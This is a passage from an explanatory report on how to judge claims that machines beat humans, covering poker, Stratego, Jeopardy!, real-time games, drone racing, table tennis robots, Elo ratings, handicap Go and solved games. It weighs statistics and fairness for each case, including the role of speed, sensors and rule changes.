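This is zero when q is one third. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent should always call, and bluffing loses money. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold, and bluffing makes money. If a search finds bluffing profitable and therefore always recommends it, the opponent should always call, and the profit disappears. The program has to find the right frequency, which it cannot do by examining only the cards it holds.

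Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. A rock-paper-scissors program that learns to beat its latest version will move from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that such games often lead to an equilibrium in which players randomise. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time.

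One solution is to search over probabilities. In poker, the program considers how likely each player is to hold each possible hand, given the betting so far, instead of evaluating a single pair of hands. This takes more computation as the number of possibilities grows. Sokota and colleagues note that it is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold 1,326 different hands, but not in Stratego, which has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

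### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus for two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have. Before the match, Libratus played a simplified version of the game against itself. At each decision it tracked *regret*, how much more each alternative would have earned than its current strategy, and then chose high-regret actions more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy from this process approaches a Nash equilibrium. During the match, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of each hand.

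In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, who shared $200,000 according to their results. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, or $1,766,250 in play money. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the professionals and gave one the same cards that Libratus held against the other. Brown and Sandholm calculated that chance alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches.

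Each night during the match, the program calculated better responses to some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used to look for weaknesses. Because the program kept changing, the result shows less about whether a person could eventually beat one fixed version.

Pluribus extended this work to six-player hold'em in 2019. With more than two players, following an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing on average, so the evidence of the program's strength had to come from play. Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against groups of five professionals. After a statistical correction for luck, it won by an estimated 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The margin is nearly two standard errors above zero, which is good evidence that Pluribus was ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. In a separate test, two professionals each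 played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Pluribus won by 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players usually learn what an opposing piece is only when it fights. The program Ataraxos learned by self-play to arrange and move its pieces. To keep it from cycling through the same strategies, Sokota and colleagues allowed large changes early in training and smaller ones later. A gradually weakening penalty kept the program from becoming too predictable.

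Ataraxos also has a *belief network*, which was trained to guess what the hidden pieces are, using self-play games where the right answers were available. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces and plays its candidate moves forward under each one. It then slightly raises the probability of the moves that did well. Search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218, but when the team removed the limit on how far search could depart from the trained strategy, the rating fell to 1733. The unlimited search had found moves that worked against the program's own strategy but failed against other opponents.

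The training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

The test of Ataraxos is a good model for a match between a person and a program. Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, played 20 games over three weeks, with time to rest and prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

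Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. To judge whether this could be luck, imagine that the two sides were equally strong and set the draws aside. Each of the other 16 games is then like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses can fall in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. Only one of these gives the program 16 wins, and 16 of them give it 15 wins and a loss. The chance of a result at least this good is therefore

(1 + 16) / 65,536 ≈ 0.00026

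or about one in 3,900. This is a *binomial test*. It gives the probability of such a score if the players were equal, which is different from the probability that they were equal.

If Niemeijer improved during the series by learning from each game, the coin-toss model understates how well Ataraxos did. But if he formed a wrong theory about the program, he might have lost several games for the same reason, and those games would be weaker evidence than independent ones. Neither possibility suggests that a match won 15–1 was close.

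The series involved only one person, but Ataraxos also played 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship, winning 38 and losing two. Together, these results are strong evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman at Stratego. The evidence for DeepNash was weaker. Sokota and colleagues point out that its 42 wins in 50 online games came on a site that most players had left, against opponents who didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including one to Niemeijer.

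Even a 50-game series can be inconclusive. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, a simpler form of Ataraxos without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. A player exactly as strong as Niemeijer would do at least that well about 28% of the time. When it used search, the program won a second series by 31 wins to 14, with five draws.

### The Generals.io agent

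In *Generals.io*, players expand armies across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, mostly out of each other's sight. Both sides move every half second. Straka and colleagues borrowed a training shortcut from Ataraxos, discarding moves whose results were close to the network's predictions and training on the rest. This saved computing time, but they still had to train a new network for *Generals.io*.

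Two players moving at random on a full-sized map rarely capture a base, so the network would almost never have received a reward at the start of self-play. The team therefore began with the bases two to six squares apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. The final training run took seven days on four graphics processors.

From April to June 2026, one fixed version of the agent played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder, where the site pairs players automatically. It won 82.5% of them and came first in all ten weekly standings. These were ordinary games rather than a prepared match like Niemeijer's, but they covered many opponents and playing styles.

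The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, a score that an equal player would almost never achieve. It beat shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32–18, which an equal player would match or exceed about 3% of the time. Straka and colleagues included in that total eight games played after the two-month test ended, of which the agent won seven. Without those games the score was 25–17, which an equal player would match or exceed about 14% of the time.

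They also recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 games, and the agent came first under every method. Under Elo, the estimated chance that some other player deserved at least as high a rating ranged from 0.3% to 25%, depending on how heavily the calculation weighted recent games. The 25% came from a setting that mostly reflects each player's last ten or so games, so a short run of good results can lift someone to the top.

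## Contests decided partly by speed and senses

A machine can win a quiz, a drone race or a table tennis match by reacting sooner than its opponent, unlike in *Generals.io*, where every player moves once per half second, however quick they are. The machine may also see more than its opponent, or play under rules that leave out the parts of the contest it cannot handle. Such a win may owe more to quick reactions and good sensors than to good decisions.

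### Watson and the buzzer

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete to answer clues on almost any subject. A wrong answer loses money, so contestants need to judge how likely they are to be right. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe how IBM's quiz program did this:

1. Watson analysed the clue to work out what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a country or a chess move.
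2. It searched stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, without using the internet, and collected several hundred candidate answers.
3. A quick filter cut these to about 100.
4. The program looked for passages supporting each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scoring components rated the evidence.
5. It merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and turned the scores into an estimate of the chance that each answer was right. Training on questions with known answers had set how much each score counted.

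The answer to one clue was the man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. A stored passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Counting shared words gives Ford and Nixon almost the same score, but a component that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher because he was the one pardoned. The whole process took two hours per question on one processor, so IBM spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores to answer in three to five seconds.

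Watson won its two-game *Jeopardy!* match in early 2011 with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls headlines around the world saying a computer was better than human experts at answering questions. But contestants can usually answer only after winning a race to press a buzzer, so the scores depended partly on speed.

On *Jeopardy*, contestants may press the buzzer once the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for a quarter of a second, according to a former champion's account in Discover's *Jeopardy Champion*. People try to anticipate the light. Watson didn't have to, because it received an electronic signal when the light came on and then triggered a mechanical finger, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*.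 An IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011) that the show had insisted on a physical button for fairness. A person who timed the light perfectly could still beat Watson to the buzzer, but not reliably.

Speed alone can let one player answer five times as many clues as an equally knowledgeable opponent. Suppose two players each know 80% of the answers, independently of each other. If they are equally quick, each answers 48% of the clues: the 16% that only that player knows, and half of the 64% that both know. If one player is always quicker, that player answers 80% and the other answers only 16%.

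Jennings made a similar point in an article reprinted in Hot Air's *What it's like to get whipped by a computer on Jeopardy* (2011), writing that the fastest thumb wins more games between people than the fastest brain. A reader's letter in Machine Design's *Unfair advantage* (2011) argued that IBM should have built a delay into Watson's buzzer. Watson may also have had a head start in reading, because it received each clue as a text file when the clue appeared on screen, while the human players had to read it as the host spoke. A blog post at UMBC, a university in Maryland, raised this possibility but expressed doubt that it was unfair, since people and computers each have natural advantages.

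Some evidence about Watson's knowledge doesn't depend on the buzzer. Ferrucci and colleagues tested Watson on past clues, and by 2010 it could attempt 70% of them and get about 85% of those right. During his 74-game winning streak, Jennings answered 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right. He could answer only when he beat two other people to the buzzer, so he must have known the answers to more than 62%. The comparison suggests that Watson was close to a champion's level the year before the match, but doesn't show that it knew more.

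The final clue of each game also involves no buzzer, since every player writes down an answer. In the first game, Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, but the scores show that both humans were right. All three players answered the final clue of the second game correctly. Two clues are far too few to rank the players, but these results don't support the headlines.

Watson did have an advantage in one kind of judgement. According to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014), it could calculate how much to bet, and how confident to be before buzzing, far more precisely than people can during a game. IBM and the producers also made the game easier for Watson by leaving out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. The result is good evidence that Watson could beat champions at this slightly reduced version of *Jeopardy!*, but much weaker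 evidence that it was better than they were at answering questions. IBM later tried to apply the system to medicine.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Real-time video games pose the same problem, but designers can limit what a program sees and how fast it acts. In *StarCraft II*, players gather resources, build armies and direct dozens of units at once, without taking turns. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned first from human games and then by playing against a league of other versions of itself.

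In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two *StarCraft II* professionals 5–0 each. A person sees a small part of the map at a time and has to move the camera to look elsewhere, while this version received information about every visible unit at once. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, but in battles, where bursts of speed matter most, it could briefly exceed 1,000, all precisely aimed. In a live game the following month, a version that had to use a camera lost to one of the same professionals. That version had trained for only a week, so the loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

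DeepMind tightened the limits before testing AlphaStar on the public European ladder later in 2019. The program had to use the game's camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region, with each of the game's three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is much better evidence of good decisions than the earlier 10–0 record, although the program could still click more accurately than a person. The result isn't superhuman performance, because the remaining 0.2% included the best professionals, and DeepMind never staged a formal match between them and this version.

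OpenAI Five played *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five players, each controlling one character, or hero, try to destroy the other team's base. The program read the state of the game directly as numbers instead of looking at a screen, and it reacted in about 200 milliseconds, roughly as fast as a human.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. An equally strong team would do that a quarter of the time. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams. Most of these opponents were much weaker than OG, so the large number of games is better evidence of the program's reliability than of its lead over the best players.

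The restriction to 17 of the game's 117 heroes was a bigger limitation. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million ways to pick two opposing teams of five, while 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. Professionals spend years learning how heroes work together and against each other, and most of that knowledge did not apply in these matches. The rules also excluded some items that let a player control several units. OpenAI retired the program that month, before it had played the full game, so its record is evidence of championship-level play in a much smaller version of *Dota 2*.

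### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots steer small aircraft through gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Because the race is physical, a program has to deal with vibration, blurred images and imperfect motors. The University of Zurich's Swift, built with Intel and announced in 2023, carried its own camera and computer, and learned to fly mainly by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

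Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. If it and the pilots were evenly matched, it would win at least 15 about 21% of the time, so the races alone don't prove that it was better. It also set the fastest time on the track, half a second ahead of the best human time.

Swift and the human pilots each had advantages. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and its motion sensor detected movement that a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera supplied 30 images a second, while the pilots' supplied 120. Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. Pilots could often continue after a crash, which Swift had not trained to do, and they also coped better with changes in lighting.

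In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing championship in Abu Dhabi, then beat human pilots, including three former champions of the professional Drone Champions League, in a knockout event. The drone relied on one forward-facing camera, so its view was similar to a pilot's. That made the event a fairer test of the senses than most physical contests, but a knockout involves few races, and the drone still reacted faster than any person.

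### Ace, the table tennis robot

Ace has a much larger advantage in what it can see. Sony built a full-sized court for the robot at its Tokyo headquarters and put cameras around it, so opponents have to play there. Nine ordinary cameras track the ball's position 200 times a second. Three other systems measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second, using event-based sensors, which respond only to changes in brightness. The racket is on an arm with two sliding joints and six rotating ones, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*.

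Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that the whole Ace system responds in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A fast shot travels at roughly 20 metres a second. At that speed, a ball would cross the 2.74-metre table in 137 milliseconds if it didn't slow down. It would travel about 40 centimetres before Ace responded and 4.6 metres before an elite player did. Human players therefore have to start moving before they can react to the ball, guided partly by the opponent's body movements. Ace can wait for the ball, and it gives its opponents few such cues. In comments that Sony AI provided and Dunham quoted for Reuters, Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace, said she couldn't sense which shots it struggled with.

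In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. In December it beat one professional and lost to another, according to Sony AI (2026). The team then gave it a larger network, stronger motors and slightly faster ball detection, and retrained it partly on shots from its earlier matches. From February to April 2026 it played eight more professionals in best-of-three matches, with these results from Sony AI:

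| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's win rate | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | Women's 195 | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | Women's 32 | 75%, then 100% three weeks later | No |
| Ono | Men's 296 | 0% | No |
| Okano | Men's 179 | 100% | No |
| Kihara | Women's 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | Women's 5 | 100% | Yes |

Ace lost most of its matches against Ryuzaki, and Ono, the only opponent it never beat, had a lower best ranking than the other three men. Some games ended 11–10, although the usual international rules require a two-point lead to win. After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought it could rank among the top ten women but only around 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. Ace plays at a professional level, but it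 isn't superhuman at table tennis. Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, agrees that some people are still better.

These professionals were also new to Ace, and longer series might go differently. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both won and lost against the robot, said in comments provided by Sony AI that Ace answered a complex serve with a complex return, but that a simple serve with little spin gave him an easier ball to attack. Dunham quotes Peter Dürr, who leads the project, as saying that professionals are very good at adapting and finding weaknesses, and that his team is still working on this.

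The main dispute about fairness concerns the robot's senses. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, praised the achievement in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), but said Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques". He thought a person with two eyes had little chance against so many cameras. Michael Spranger, president of Sony AI, said in the same article that a superhuman robot would be easy to build if it could simply catch the ball and fire it back faster than anyone could return it. His team instead tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's, so that it would have to win through tactics and skill.

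Spranger's argument addresses only part of Billingsley's criticism. Limits on the arm make Ace's shots comparable to a person's, but they don't change its perception or response time, and Dürr himself calls its reaction time and its reading of spin superhuman. However, the professionals put more spin on the ball than Ace can, so the robot isn't ahead in every physical respect. Its wins show that sensing, control and shot selection together can beat professionals, but not how much each contributes.

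### Why sprint records say little about intelligence

In August 2026 a headless humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at the World Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The same model ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record, according to Gulf News' *Humanoid robots outpace human records at World Robot Games in Beijing* (2026). Other robots failed to start or fell over. Hou Yali, a 72-year-old spectator, said the races were "not a test of intelligence" and that she would like to see robots do housework.

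She was right about the record, though running on two legs is a hard control problem. A robot has to adjust its balance at every step, and many still can't do this reliably, as the collapses at the start showed. But once a robot can stay upright, its top speed depends heavily on its motors and leg length. With weaker motors, Tiangong Ultra could be slower than an amateur runner even if its control program balanced just as well.

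How much a win shows about a machine's intelligence depends on what limits the best people at the task. Sprinters are limited by their muscles and tendons, while chess champions are limited mainly by how well they find and judge moves. A program that beats the chess champion therefore seems more significant than a car that outruns Usain Bolt. Table tennis lies in between, because players need fast bodies and must predict where the ball will go.

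The humanoids in the table tennis event at the same games also relied on outside help. They had no onboard vision, and ten cameras around the table tracked the play for them, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). A robot that needs this equipment cannot play in a hall that lacks it.

### Separating judgement from speed

One way to separate these advantages is to limit the machine to human-level inputs and reaction times, retrain it under those limits, and measure its performance again. Without retraining, a program that has learned to react in 20 milliseconds may play badly when a delay is added, even if it could learn to anticipate.

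Let W(d) be the machine's win rate against a fixed group of opponents when it responds after d milliseconds. An invented robot wins 90% of its matches at 20 milliseconds and 60% at 230, the human figure. The contribution of speed is then

W(20) − W(230) = 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points

A system that still wins more than half its matches at human speed must have another advantage. It could be better judgement, sharper vision or a more accurate arm, so a tester who wants to isolate judgement would have to cap the other two as well. Testing several reaction delays would show whether the system's advantage fades gradually or disappears at some threshold.

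OpenAI roughly tested this in 2018 by raising its *Dota 2* program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. The company saw no evidence that the program played differently, and thought the program's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. This is useful evidence, but a series of matches at both settings would have been better.

A cap has to match the way people play. A limit on average actions per minute would not have prevented AlphaStar's bursts, and a fixed delay on Watson's buzzer would not have accounted for people's ability to anticipate the light. In a quiz, it would be simpler to remove the buzzer race and have every contestant write down an answer to every clue. A fair test of Ace's judgement would put its cameras at a player's eye level and add about 210 milliseconds of delay, so that the robot, like its opponents, would have to start moving before it could respond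 to a fast shot.

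## Ratings, handicap matches and solved games

Once a program wins every game against people, more games of the same kind cannot show how far ahead it is. Ratings can compare it with people indirectly, through games against other opponents. A handicap can give the human a real chance of winning, and a proof can show what perfect play would achieve.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system turns the gap between two ratings into a predicted score. If the opponent's rating is D points higher than the player's, the player's expected score per game is

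E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a player rated 400 points lower expects 1/11, or about 0.09. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant, 10 for top chess players. Anyone who keeps beating the prediction gains points until the predictions fit.

The highest human chess rating that AI Impacts lists is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. Against an engine rated 3500, D is 618, so his expected score is

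1 / (1 + 10^1.545) ≈ 1/36 ≈ 0.03

In 100 games he could expect five or six draws and no wins.

This calculation wrongly treats the two ratings as points on one scale. The formula uses only differences, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool of players would not change any prediction. The developers of the open-source chess engine LCZero list it at 0 and Stockfish at 49 after a 100-game match. Stockfish scored 57 points to 43, and 400 × log₁₀(57/43) is 49, so these ratings measure the gap between the two engines and not their strength against people.

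Games between engines and people could make ratings in the two rating pools comparable, but top players rarely play serious games against engines they expect to lose to. An engine's strength also depends on its hardware and time per move, so one program can have several ratings.

Large rating gaps bring a further problem because they are usually the sum of many smaller gaps. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested two neural networks for KataGo, a free Go program based on AlphaZero's methods. The networks were rated 13,488 and 7,098, based on games between versions of KataGo. Taken literally, the rating formula predicts that the weaker network would score one point in about ten quadrillion games, which nobody could check.

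In chess, the engine is far ahead of Carlsen despite the uncertainty. If the true gap between them were 200 rating points smaller, he would expect to score 0.08 points a game, and if it were 200 larger, 0.009.

### How long programs took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has also estimated how long programs spent between the level of a human beginner and that of the best player.

| Game | Beginner level | Best human level | Later progress | Years to cross the human range |
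|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, at about 800 Elo | 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 | Best engine at 3558 in July 2020 | About 49 |
| Checkers | Between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994, with Chinook | Proof of the game's result in 2007 | 33 to 38 |

Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points in the 49 years before 2006, or 43 a year. Over the next 14 years they gained 656, or 47 a year. On these figures, progress did not slow when programs reached the best human level, which suggests that this level is not a natural limit for machines. All the added strength was at chess, so the engines stayed as narrow as before.

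The dates are rough. The 1957 rating comes from a graph in a book that gives no source for it, and the 2006 crossing comes from comparing a Swedish list of engine ratings with human ratings. At 47 points a year, a 100-point error in matching the two scales would move the crossing by about two years. The checkers history relies mostly on Wikipedia, and AI Impacts itself calls the data somewhat unreliable.

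### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones in each of three games against KataGo in Seoul. He said he chose two because he considered it impossible to beat AI on even terms, thought three stones would probably favour him, and saw two as worth trying (이, 2026, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*).

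Shin had five hours per game, and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that the organisers also made it stop computing during Shin's turns. In a game of 290 moves, KataGo could therefore compute for at most 48 minutes.

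Shin began each game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, but a program makes such estimates by assuming that play will continue as it does in its own games. He lost the first game. The American Go teacher Nate Morse says in an interview with Lantz in *go lives* that KataGo's strange opening move unsettled Shin, who took it as a sign that the program was choosing moves to exploit him, played too defensively, and later attacked too hard to make up for it. Shin's estimated chances began to fall after move 70, KataGo was ahead by move 102, and Shin resigned after 245 moves.

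For the second game, Shin picked a complicated opening sequence he had memorised. It ran to move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. A fight in the centre later cut his estimated chance of winning to 89%, but he won by 4½ points. In the third game he mostly avoided fighting and won by 11½ points, taking the match 2–1.

Few people had expected this. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success.

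### What two stones are worth

A two-stone handicap is equivalent to Black playing a move, White passing and Black playing again. Black is two moves ahead before White's first move and one ahead after it, or one and a half on average. In an even game, White receives points for moving second, and Morse estimates the fair amount at about 7½. KataGo received only half a point, which rules out a tie. Shin started 17 to 18½ points ahead, according to reports of the match.

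Handicap games measure a large gap in strength better than games on equal terms. If a person's chance of beating the program on equal terms is either one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, it would take thousands of games to tell which. With a large enough head start, the person wins some games and loses others, so each result is informative, and the size of the head start measures the gap.

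Shin's result suggests that the gap was around two stones under the conditions of this match, but three games are too few to be sure. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least two of three half the time, but a player with a 25% chance would still do so 16% of the time. Morse says FineArt, another strong Go program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games at one minute per move against professionals. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two of three less than 3% of the time. So Shin probably did better than professionals usually do in those fast games, though his skill, the five hours and KataGo's settings could all have contributed.

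The settings mattered because KataGo has a handicap mode, which the organisers apparently left off. Its developers trained this mode on games in which one copy of the program searched more than the other. The copy that searched more learned to choose moves that a weaker opponent would probably answer wrongly. Morse thinks this mode would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin. The sponsors may switch it on next year and let KataGo compute during the human's turns.

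In the third game Shin gave up only about seven points of his starting lead, roughly what moving first is worth. Morse doesn't believe this means Shin could hold KataGo to a close game with no extra stones, even if he moved first and White received no compensation. Shin was deliberately giving up points to simplify the position, and a player without a lead would fall behind by doing that.

Several headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, announced a comeback victory over KataGo in the headline and mentioned the two-stone handicap in a photo caption. On a discussion site, a reader replying to CobraCommander admitted assuming from a headline that the games were even. Someone who read only the headline would conclude that people had caught up with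 Go programs, but Shin himself thought before the match that nobody could beat them without a head start.

### How the checkers proof works

Ratings and handicaps compare players with one another, but a proof that solves a game makes it possible to compare them with perfect play. Husna and Müller define *solving* a game as finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible outcome, however the opponent plays. Schaeffer's team, which had built Chinook, solved checkers in 2007 and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

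The proof joins a search forwards from the start of the game to databases that the team built backwards from its end. To build a database, a program begins with positions in which the player to move has already lost. It then applies two rules:

- If some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, the position is a win.
- If every move leaves the opponent in a won position, the position is a loss.

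The program repeats these rules until nothing changes, and any position left over is a draw.

A small game illustrates both halves of the method. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. An empty pile is a loss for the player to move, so piles of one and two are wins. A pile of three is a loss, because either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. Suppose the database stops there and the game starts with five counters. A forward search tries taking two and finds in the database that the remaining pile of three is a loss for the opponent, which proves that five is a win without a search of the other move.

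Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to work through backwards. The team built databases for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, about 265 times as many as Chinook had in 1994. A forward search then had to connect the starting position to these databases. To show that Black can at least draw, the search needed only one good enough move for each Black turn, but it had to answer every possible move by White. A second search did the same for White. Ignoring one side's alternatives saved a huge amount of work, as it does in alpha-beta pruning, but the project still took about 10¹⁴ calculations over 18 years.

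Chinook's evaluation function helped decide which lines to examine first, but the proof doesn't depend on its estimates or on any human opponent. The result is certain, unlike any match score, but it is also extremely narrow, since the 39 trillion stored results are useless in any other game.

The checkers proof is a *weak solution*, which guarantees the right result from the starting position only. It may not give a move if the player following it makes a mistake or begins from another position. A *strong solution* gives the right result and a best move for every legal position. Researchers produced one in 2002 for awari, an African game in which players move seeds around a row of pits. According to Husna and Müller, its creators checked two top awari programs that people had thought were almost perfect and found that they had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

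### Limit hold'em and Othello

Working backwards through positions fails in poker because players cannot see each other's cards. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta instead applied a regret-based method to two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The method is related to the one behind Libratus, and the computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

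The resulting strategy is not exactly perfect. Its *exploitability*, the most that an ideal opponent could gain against it beyond what perfect play would allow, is just under 0.001 big blinds per hand. Bowling's team called the game "essentially" solved and justified the word by imagining a lifetime of poker. A person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. Luck typically moves the result of one hand by around five big blinds, so the standard error of the average is

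5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds

Even an opponent who played ideally against the program for a lifetime would have an expected lead of only about one and a half standard errors, which is too small to distinguish reliably from luck.

In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa announced a weak solution of Othello. With perfect play, the game is a draw. He used an existing program's estimates to guess which positions with 36 empty squares would be enough for a proof, then searched those positions exactly with a modified version of the program. This came 26 years after Logistello beat Murakami 6–0, so a program can be far better than any person long before anyone knows what perfect play looks like.

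### Perfect play and winning play

A perfect strategy is not always the best one against an opponent who makes mistakes. Suppose someone plays rock half the time in rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy of choosing at random breaks even against this player. Always choosing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game. But it would lose every game to an opponent who noticed and switched to scissors.

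The same trade-off exists in games with no hidden information. A program that follows the checkers proof cannot lose from the starting position. But the proof, like Chinook's minimax search, doesn't favour moves that set traps, so the program may draw with a decent amateur whom Tinsley would have beaten. AI Impacts similarly says that checkers programs could still improve at beating weaker players after 2007. A program can therefore play perfectly and still not be superhuman at winning games. KataGo's handicap mode instead plays moves that would be worse against an equal opponent, because a weaker one is likely to make mistakes.

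### How close Go programs are to perfect play

KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the largest Go board with a full proof is 5×5, or possibly 5×6, compared with the standard 19×19. Wu had KataGo analyse the 7×7 board for months, and it found surprising moves that improved on human analysis by a point or two, but he still calls the result a strong program's guess. On 9×9, KataGo often gives one side about a 70% chance of winning. Wu points out that this alone shows the board isn't solved, because a solved position has a definite result.

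Husna and Müller tested KataGo against perfect play on larger boards. They used endgame puzzles that split into small independent parts, so an exact solver can solve them completely. White could win each puzzle by half a point, so a single mistake would lose the game. With a short search, KataGo's stronger network found a winning move in 74% of the 22 original puzzles. Longer searches improved the results at first and then made them worse. From a set of easier positions, KataGo kept the win against the solver 90.8% of the time. These results show that a program far stronger than any person can misplay positions with a known solution. They don't measure how often KataGo errs in ordinary games, because mathematicians designed the original puzzles to be hard.

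Morse is fairly confident that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than 14 points on a full board, and thinks the margin might be under eight. If he is right, KataGo is closer to perfect play than Shin is to KataGo. His main reason is that the best programs can barely beat one another. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because programs that learned in similar ways may share mistakes that games between them would not expose.

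## Benchmark scores set against human baselines

Researchers use benchmarks to compare machines with people on tasks such as labelling photographs or transcribing phone calls, where there is no opponent to beat and no perfect play to compute. They set a system's score on a fixed test with an answer key beside a human baseline. Researchers usually measure that baseline once, with a few people, and often on only some of the test items. It then stays the same while research teams submit better systems for years. A claim that machines have passed human level therefore rests on comparing the best of many systems with the particular people who supplied the baseline.

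### ImageNet and one trained annotator

The ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a Microsoft paper from February 2015, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the 100,000 test images, just below the published human figure of 5.1%.

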